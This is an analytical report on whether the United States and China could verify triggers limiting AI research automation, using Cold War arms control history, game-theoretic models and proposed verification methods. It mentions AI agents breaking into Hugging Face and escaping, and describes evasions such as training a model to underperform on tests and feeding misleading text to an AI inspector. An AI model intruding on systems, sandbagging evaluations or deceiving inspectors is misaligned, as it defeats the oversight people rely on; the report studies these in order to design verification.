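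Work inside a data centre is more like the biological programme, because the same equipment and skills serve both harmless and restricted purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes different checks for hardware and research, which fits the Cold War record. The agreement would track chips physically and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, but it would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to check its restrictions on research.

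Accidents can also expose both biological weapons work and AI research, as when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The anthrax was itself evidence of what the laboratory had been handling, while the break-in was much weaker evidence of how OpenAI did its ordinary research.

The Soviet state could impose one cover story on all of Biopreparat's institutes. Private AI companies compete for staff, customers and investors, which makes a secret of that size harder to keep for 16 years. Competition also gives them a reason to boast, as Khrushchev did. An analyst who hears that a laboratory's AI agents can design experiments, and concludes that they now direct its research, repeats the mistake that American agencies made with the SS-6. Unlike those agencies, today's analysts can sometimes test the product.

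Research automation changes quickly, which makes the comparison less encouraging. American agencies took four years to correct their missile gap estimates, while Claude's role in Anthropic's research changed greatly in six months, by the company's own measure. The number of launchers changes slowly enough for a count to support a forecast. In September 1961 the agencies could say that the Soviet force would "not increase markedly during the months immediately ahead". No foreign analyst could safely make such a forecast about research automation, even after a perfect inspection.

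Laboratories that publish reveal more to a rival than Biopreparat did, and a rival can also learn something when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. An AI company's silence is harder to interpret, because the company may only be protecting its products from competitors.

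Mutual visits to AI laboratories would raise the problem that defeated Open Skies in 1955, when the Soviet Union clearly had more secrecy to lose than the United States. The problem would be harder now because each government could reasonably think the visits favoured the other. China might lose more secrecy, because outsiders know less about how its laboratories work, while the United States might give away more valuable methods, because its laboratories are probably further ahead.

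## Theory: when unequal detection prevents agreement

Open Skies failed partly because Moscow would have lost more secrecy than Washington from the same flights. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a similar problem explains why most arms races never end in an agreement. Arming is expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that leaves them just as secure for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could end its rival's fear by letting it look wherever it likes, and ask why states so rarely do.

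Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who can expose cheating may also learn other things. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also sees how to attack it. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (their "transparency requirement") but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (their "security requirement"). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement.

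### How much a state has to see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly while the other watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state spots it with probability τ. With some of the symbols changed, cheating doesn't pay as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλG − k.

R is the two states' joint gain from the deal, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more the cheater values success than being caught and punished. The secret effort costs k, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

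Suppose G is four times R and the effort costs nothing. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs a one in three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, it needs a three in four chance. Doubling the programme's speed more than doubles the required chance of detection, which is a problem for a trigger that a laboratory could cross within weeks.

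The model may be too optimistic about research automation because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it so that its rival knows. A government whose laboratories had automated their research could say nothing and still benefit from better AI models.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could make inspections as thorough as they needed. Agreement fails when inspections would also expose other secrets kept in the same place. In an AI laboratory, the record of who chose an experiment usually also describes the experiment, so an auditor checking whether AI agents were doing the research could learn the details of the research too. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states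 can arm.

### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

States can sometimes agree to limit arms without inspections. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, because a battleship took years to build and shipyards were hard to hide. They never agreed on similar limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. A state may oppose inspections to hide a weakness. Britain did so partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

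Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also protected him. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

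Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. That goes further than their evidence, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam anyway. But the case does support the narrower claim that refusing inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. A Chinese laboratory that turned away American auditors might be hiding automated research or protecting a training method it had spent years developing.

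The conflict can also ease. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time. The US government eventually realised it couldn't accept such visits to its own factories. For the 1987 treaty, negotiators settled for continuous access to one production site on each side. A sensor at the site could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought they would see enough.

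### Uses that look alike

How easy a technology is to limit depends partly on whether outsiders can tell its restricted uses from its harmless ones. It also depends on how many other uses the technology has, because inspectors can learn about those too. The history of arms control includes examples of each combination of these two factors.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: satellites could check the limits | Warships: spies and newspapers could check the limits |
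| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted inspectors | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of talks failed |

Uranium enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and satellite photographs aren't enough to tell which a plant is making. Many governments have let international inspectors in, partly because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in having inspectors who could assure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

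Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning these weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and American negotiators refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify. Inspections might have helped, but the administration feared they would expose too much about other American space systems.

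Research automation has both of the satellites' disadvantages. It looks like ordinary computing, and because companies use the same models for many other purposes, an inspector could learn about their products, customers and perhaps military contracts. Even a laboratory with no military customers would be hard to check, because the inspector would have to distinguish one kind of civilian work from another.

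A technology's position in the table can change. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos and launched its space rockets from large, well-known sites. Satellites, though, became harder to tell apart over the same period. So an assessment of whether two governments could verify limits on AI research in 2026 may not hold in 2030.

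### Evidence that a state can't show

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory tells the CIA that AI agents now choose nearly all of the laboratory's experiments, and that this meets an agreed trigger. To invoke the trigger, Washington would have to accuse Beijing. Explaining how it knew could lead Chinese investigators to the engineer, but without an explanation other governments might not believe the accusation.

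Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) describes this problem in nuclear intelligence. A state faces the dilemma when it would gain from exposing a breach but would suffer if others changed their behaviour in response. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, also covers war crimes, trade and investment. According to the book, Germany once released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

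Governments often stay silent instead. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. In an early draft of the book, Carnegie and Carson recount that American officials withheld the evidence even though they recognised that publishing it would help other countries to act. The draft adds that a state can't simply publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, because other governments need those details to check the claim and have reason to doubt an accuser with a stake in the outcome.

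Sometimes a state has a second source that it is willing to reveal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy allowed his ambassador to show U-2 photographs at the United Nations. According to War on the Rocks, the world learned only later that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet officer who had called the missile gap a hoax. Even so, the director of the CIA concluded in 1963 that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. For research automation, a government may have no source that it is willing to reveal, because the best evidence would probably come from a person or an intercepted message, the sources that governments least want to expose.

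Secret evidence would have some use in an agreement between two countries. A government that cheated already knows it did, so Washington could confront Beijing privately or resume its own research without revealing the evidence. But Congress, allies and American companies would want to know why the pause had ended. If the accusation was wrong, Beijing would know it had kept its word and could see the secret evidence as Washington's excuse to leave the agreement.

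Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that receives evidence in confidence, checks it and announces only its conclusion. Almost half of the international organisations they studied have some procedure for handling sensitive information. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed such a procedure, American intelligence helped it to indict Slobodan Milošević. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control, although sharing it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the verification body.

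The solution would be harder to apply to the United States and China. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The protections were still worth having because they kept out most countries. A body that judged accusations about AI research would have to keep out the United States and China themselves, which are among the world's most capable intruders. Each government could also share only the evidence that suited it.

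A state may stay silent about a violation even when disclosure would not endanger its sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule by revealing how often states break it, so governments that want to preserve the rule sometimes hide what they know. NIPP (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Either motive could lead a government to ignore a crossed trigger. A government deciding whether to accept a trigger should therefore consider both how many crossings it would notice and how many it would be willing and able to act on.

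### A worked example

The formula below is a simple illustration that doesn't come from any of these scholars, and its numbers are invented. A state accepts a trigger if

B > r(1 − p)L + S + fK.

- B is the benefit of mutual restraint.
- r is the chance that the rival crosses the trigger and conceals it.
- p is the chance that the state detects a concealed crossing.
- L is the loss from a crossing that it fails to detect.
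- S is the cost of the secrets that it reveals under the agreement.
- f is the chance of a false alarm, and K is the cost of one.

Let B be 10, L be 40 and r be 0.5 for both countries. Suppose that, for a compute threshold, S is 1, the United States would detect 60 per cent of concealed Chinese crossings, and China would detect 90 per cent of American ones. If there are no false alarms, the American cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 + 1 = 9, just below the benefit of 10, so the United States accepts.

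| Trigger | American p | Chinese p | S | f | American cost | Chinese cost | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | Both |
| Declared share of research done by AI | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 9 | China only |
| Declared share, with revealing audits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Declared share, with discreet audits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Both |
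| Compute threshold, with false alarms (K = 20) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 5 | China only |

Audits mainly help the state that sees less. When the two countries rely on declarations, the American cost is 17 and the Chinese cost is 9. Revealing audits reduce the American cost to 12 but raise the Chinese cost to 12, because China already sees fairly well and would give up secrets for little new information. Discreet audits reduce both costs to 8, a drop of 9 for the United States but only 1 for China. China would accept them, but it would have little reason to push for them and might ask for something in return.

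The compute threshold is fragile because the American cost is close to the benefit, so a false alarm rate of 10 per cent is enough to make the United States refuse. Accepting weaker evidence might not help, because if p rose to 0.7 and f to 0.2, the cost would still be 11. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, though a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises. A modest rate matters in this example because the deal was only just acceptable.

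Secret evidence can have the same effect. Suppose there are no false alarms, but the United States can't act on one in ten of the crossings it detects because the evidence is secret. The probability that it detects a crossing and can act on it falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and its loss rises to 10.2. It would refuse the compute threshold, even though it could detect crossings as well as before.

### If the two countries swapped places

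The United States refuses more often in this example only because it has the lower detection probabilities. Suppose the two countries swapped probabilities. Without false alarms, both would still accept the compute threshold, but the costs would be 3 for the United States and 9 for China. The United States would accept a declared share of research, at a cost of 9, and China would refuse it, at a cost of 17. With false alarms, China would be the one to refuse the compute threshold. The results for audits would not change, because audits give both countries the same view.

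In these examples, both governments want restraint equally and suspect each other equally. One refuses only because it can see less of what the other is doing, though the other could easily mistake the refusal for bad faith. It is unclear whether the United States or China can see more of the other's research, so it is also unclear which would be more likely to refuse a trigger based on that research.

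### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the chance of cheating, r, as fixed, but a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Suppose instead that r equals 1 − p, so that cheating becomes less likely as detection improves. The cost of the revealing audits, which both countries refused when r was fixed, then falls from 12 to 9.6, and both accept them. For a declared share without audits, the American cost rises from 17 to 26.6, because detection is poor and cheating is therefore more likely than the fixed r assumed.

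The model also gives both countries the same benefit from restraint. If American laboratories are ahead, Washington may think that a pause helps China to catch up. If the American benefit were 8 instead of 10, Washington would refuse the compute threshold. States also negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival, which Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists as one of three purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, two rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before technical questions about enforcing it matter. Even if they are, each may hold out for better terms and lose an agreement that both would have accepted.

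The harm from revealed secrets would probably also differ between the two countries, but they could try to reduce it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of joint research and finds that verification may be one of the more suitable areas, although any cooperation on AI safety can expose sensitive information. In the example, a method that halved the harm from the revealing audits would turn two refusals into two acceptances.

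A false alarm would harm both countries. If American analysts wrongly accused China and Washington ended the pause, China would lose the benefits of restraint as well, so China's losses from false alarms depend partly on the quality of American intelligence. The formula also ignores domestic politics. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A new president might accept a trigger that the previous one would have refused, even if the intelligence had not changed.

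Perhaps the most important omission is that neither government knows its own detection probability, because an intelligence service cannot count the crossings it misses. If American officials believed they would detect 40 per cent of crossings of the compute threshold when the true figure was 60, they would put the cost at 13 and reject a deal worth having. If they believed they would detect 60 per cent of crossings of the declared share when the true figure was 20, they would put the cost at 9 and accept a deal that would actually cost them 17.

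## Which trigger definitions each state could accept

Each government can compare its evidence for different triggers, although it cannot know how many crossings it would miss. The table shows what each country can observe without the other's help, based only on public evidence. Information from one well-placed spy could change any row.

| Trigger | What Washington can see of China | What Beijing can see of the United States | Strongest source | Main blind spot |
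|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Large data centres; a national chip total whose high estimate is 2.7 times the low one | Most chip purchases and many building permits | Satellite images and sales records | Which chips do research |
| Tested capability | Open-weight models, in detail | Released models, through paid accounts with safeguards on | Tests of released models | Internal models |
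| Share of research done by AI | Occasional company claims | Company figures and METR's partial check of Anthropic | Company disclosures | Who really made the decisions |
| Pace of progress | Successive released models | Successive released models and METR's estimate for Anthropic | Repeated tests over time | Unreleased models, and the cause of any gain |
| Reported incident | Little, unless the harm reaches another country | Press reports and published investigations | Victims | Incidents that never leave the laboratory |

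Neither government appears to have said which of these triggers it would accept, so the judgements below are inferences from what each can see of the other's progress.

### A limit on computing

American officials would worry most about chips they can't locate. Their ability to tell whether China had reached a limit on its total chip stock would depend on where the limit was set. They could be fairly confident that China had not reached 5 million H100 equivalents, which is just above ChinaTalk's highest estimate, but they could not tell whether it had reached 3 million, which is within the range of estimates.

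Beijing can count American chips more precisely, but it can't see which laboratory is using them on a given day. It would therefore find a limit on a single training run harder to check than a limit on the country's total stock of chips.

A limit on training runs is also easy to get around. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵, declare it finished, and a month later start a "new" run that improves the same model with another 5 × 10²⁵. The model's training would total 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither run would exceed the limit. The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prevent this by setting a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. But a laboratory could also stop training and run thousands of research agents on a model it already has. It could hand over nearly all of its research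 to them without starting a run that the limit covers.

Both governments could probably accept a limit on large data centres if each gave the other a list of its sites, let inspectors visit them and named the customers who rent the most computing. Inspectors who count chips learn fairly little about how a laboratory trains its models. They would learn where the chips are, which would be useful to military planners, but satellites already show most of the largest sites.

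### A tested capability

The United States can download DeepSeek's latest model and test it for as long as it likes, but it would suspect that DeepSeek's researchers use a better one. China has stronger grounds to suspect the same of Anthropic, because METR has described some of Anthropic's unreleased models.

A laboratory could stay below the test's threshold by never submitting its best model. If the agreement required it to submit that model, the laboratory could train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test, or withhold the software tools that make it effective. It could also divide the ability between two models, one that designs experiments and one that runs them, so that neither could complete the whole task alone.

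The two states could also dispute the results of honest tests. Suppose the trigger takes effect when a model completes at least half of a set of week-long research tasks. With 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would falsely set off the trigger about three times in ten. With 400 tasks, that falls to about one time in forty. But timing experts on 400 such tasks would take almost eight years of expert work.

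To accept this trigger as a reason to pause, each government would need testers it trusts to run secret tasks on the other's strongest internal model. The testers would also need to know that the model was the strongest. They could compare its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change, with the fingerprints of the models running on the laboratory's research chips. Calculating a fingerprint is routine, but there is no established method, trusted by both sides, for collecting one from a rival's data centre.

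A weaker version, in which the two governments meet to discuss any released model that passes a shared test, looks acceptable now. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common methods would make scores harder to dispute. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) also suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Rules of that kind would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

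### The share of research that AI does

This trigger comes closest to measuring automation, but it also depends most on trusting what the other side reports. American officials would receive a figure from a Chinese ministry, with few journalists or courts to help them check it. Chinese officials would notice that Claude rated its own role in Anthropic's work, and that much of that work was rated just below the level that counts as AI leading.

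The easiest way to stay below the threshold is to have a person approve everything. An engineer who approved 400 experiments in an eight-hour day would spend just over a minute on each, but would be recorded as having chosen them all. A company could also reduce AI's share of tasks without reducing the work AI does. If AI does 60 of 100 tasks, adding 50 small tasks for people cuts AI's share from 60 to 40 per cent.

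The two countries could prevent dilution by weighting each experiment by the computing it uses. But one very large training run launched by a person could then outweigh thousands of small experiments designed by agents.

To check the share, a foreign inspector would need task records, the agents' logs and interviews with staff, which would expose the research. Neither government is likely to accept this trigger as a reason to pause until someone can inspect the records without revealing the research. Publishing a share calculated by a common method would be an easier first step, since Anthropic already publishes a share.

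### The pace of progress

A trigger could take effect when a laboratory improves its models at twice its earlier rate. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic's speedup was plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times, so the company might have passed this trigger or been well short of it. A foreign government that tests only released models would know less.

It would also find out late, because analysts need several models to establish a trend. If a laboratory releases a model every three months and the analysts need four models, nine months pass between the first and the last. The laboratory could keep the public trend smooth by holding back a large improvement and releasing it in small steps.

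Washington would also be unsure whether fast Chinese progress came from automated research, since distillation or smuggled chips could explain it equally well. Beijing would wonder how much of an American gain came from the new data centres it can see being built.

Each laboratory could report every quarter how much computing it needs to reach a fixed result in training. The ratio between two quarters' figures would reveal much less than the method behind it. But an inspector would have to confirm the figures on internal models, and the cause of any change would still be a matter of judgement. A sudden rise in the ratio would be a good reason to ask for an explanation, but not to end an agreement.

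### A reported incident

The two governments have come closest to agreement on incidents, though they have not yet defined what counts as one. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to notify the other country would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources there without permission. Kyle Chan expected notification to require serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's test if the company had been Chinese, but it might not have met Chan's.

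Beijing would doubt whether Washington knows about incidents at American companies, since no federal law required OpenAI to report the July attack. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. China already requires this, so Washington would doubt whether Beijing would share the reports it receives.

A government could formally comply while revealing very little, by describing an escaped agent as an ordinary hacking case or reporting only what the victim already knew. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants rules against this. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* calls for the two sides to agree first on what counts as a "major risk", then settle which events they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they don't.

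With such a list, a deadline and technical staff at each end, both governments could probably agree to notify each other of incidents. A duty to pause would be harder to accept, because it would give a government that discovered an incident a strong reason to hide it. The governments would also learn little about research automation from these notifications unless each one had to describe what work the agent was doing and who had assigned it.

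### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin talks on AI safety. Four months later, a week before Xi's visit to Washington, the Los Angeles Times reported that senior American officials doubted whether anyone could credibly verify or enforce an agreement.

That same week, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the newspaper that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, especially while it believed it was behind. The article is evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, or at least wants others to think so, but it doesn't show that Beijing would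 admit inspectors.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports the dialogue. One analyst had told the Los Angeles Times that a dialogue before the summit looked "entirely unlikely". Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the AI dialogue. Both handle economic policy, so they are well placed to bargain over chips, but negotiating laboratory visits would also require intelligence and arms control officials.

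President Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced the incident channel and a plan for another dialogue by November. As it ended, Trump ruled out slowing American AI and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In early October he was still rejecting calls to work with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

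His refusal to open up to inspection matters as much for a trigger on research automation as his refusal to slow down. Beijing could check only hardware and released products unless the United States gave Chinese or neutral inspectors some access.

The tone was warmer when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the commitment may have weakened. In September the governments had agreed to establish an incident channel. By November they had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and its scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" the day after the meeting. He told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what minimal meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reports.

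Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. A promise to involve a person has the same weakness as a limit on AI's share of research, since someone can satisfy either by quickly clicking to approve what the AI produced.

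The governments then scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There is no confirmed report that it took place or produced anything.

On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays calling for more caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected slowing down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, preferred limits on systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, suggested compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself.

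These experts advise the Chinese state but don't speak for it. If officials share their views, Beijing would find it easier to accept a trigger based on incidents or dangerous behaviour than one based on the pace of progress. Even that may not happen soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

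### Ways to see more with the other side's consent

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judge that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches that states could eventually combine, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It warns that nobody has yet built many of these technologies or properly tested them against attack. Both reports can be right, because engineers can know how to build a verification method well before two hostile intelligence services would trust it.

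**Declared data centres with inspections.** Each country lists its large data centres, and inspectors from the other visit some of them at short notice. They count the chips and compare the electricity supply with the declared equipment. This is the most mature method because nuclear inspectors have worked in a similar way for decades, but the United States and China have never applied it to AI. The method fails if the list is incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme, partly at a site that international inspectors had been visiting regularly. The two countries would still need satellites and chip sales records to look for undeclared sites.

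A monitoring device attached to the cables between chips could record a fingerprint of the data that passes through, while the data itself stayed with the laboratory. If an inspector later asked what the chips had been doing on a given day, the laboratory would have to produce records that matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could also use power sensors to check that the chips were not doing other work at the same time.

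Engineers could build early versions of the devices from existing parts, but the two governments would take longer to trust them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible hidden access in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be at least as suspicious of an American device built to watch its laboratories. The two countries could design the devices together and make twice as many as they need, so that each country could take apart a random sample.

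**Re-running a sample of computations.** Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), describes how this could work for training. The chips save occasional snapshots of the model. The developer hands over a record of the training, and the inspector repeats the stretch between two snapshots to see whether it produces the same result. If a laboratory has falsified a fraction q of its record and the inspector repeats n randomly chosen stretches, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is

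1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the record were falsified, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The inspector can run the checks at the laboratory, on a small set of trusted chips, so that the data never leaves. Researchers have tested parts of the method, but different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest laboratory's results may not match the inspector's exactly.

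The method might also help to measure research automation. An inspector could take a command that started an experiment, look for it in the agents' recorded output, and re-run the agent to confirm that the model produced it. If these records covered every experiment, a random sample of about 400 experiments would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share that agents launched. A laboratory could still cheat by having an agent on an unmonitored computer write the command and a person type it in. This would be slow for thousands of experiments a day, but easy enough for the few most important ones.

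**AI inspectors.** The AI inspector suggested by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could work inside a sealed computer at the laboratory. If it answered only "yes" or "no" once a month, a year of answers would carry at most 12 bits, far too little to describe a training method. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed a similar device for nuclear material, a detector that could measure a sealed object and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the object contained weapons-grade plutonium. No arms treaty has used the detector.

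The British and Norwegian detector measured a physical property, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge whether a person had really directed an experiment. The records might also contain text written to mislead the inspector. Each government would want to examine the inspector for hidden loyalties, which researchers can't yet do reliably for large models. Of the five methods, an AI inspector would help most with measuring the share of research that is automated, but it is also the least mature.

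**Outside evaluators in companies.** METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can already examine a laboratory from inside. But METR is an American organisation invited by an American company, so Beijing would have to trust METR, accept Anthropic's redactions and believe that the US government had not swayed either organisation. Evaluators from a third country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, could examine one laboratory in each country under the same rules. They could do this with existing technology but would need permission, which President Trump's remarks in September suggest he would refuse.

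### Hardware triggers or something more

One view is that only hardware triggers are possible for now, because each country can find the other's large data centres without its help, while every other trigger depends on internal models and company records that neither will open. A supporter of this view could accept that chips are a poor measure of automation and still prefer a rule that both countries can check. However, both could keep to a limit on chips while AI agents took over all of their laboratories' research.

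The opposite view is that the two governments already see enough to go further. CAISI can test Chinese models in detail, and Chinese analysts can follow Anthropic's index and METR's reports. Each side probably also has some secret sources. A trigger can deter cheating even without near-certain detection. But each government would rely on a different kind of evidence.

The first view is more convincing for triggers that require a country to pause, because a mistake could end the agreement, and the second for triggers that only require a country to explain itself. If a released model passes a shared test, or an agent escapes, the other government could ask questions or request a visit. A false alarm would lead only to a meeting, so the trigger is easier to accept, but it also restrains countries less.

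In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about each other's compliance with their arms agreements. It settled some smaller questions in its first years, but it could not settle the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet Union denied for six years that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, then admitted it in 1989. A radar takes years to build, so Washington had time to keep asking, but the degree of research automation can change greatly in six months.
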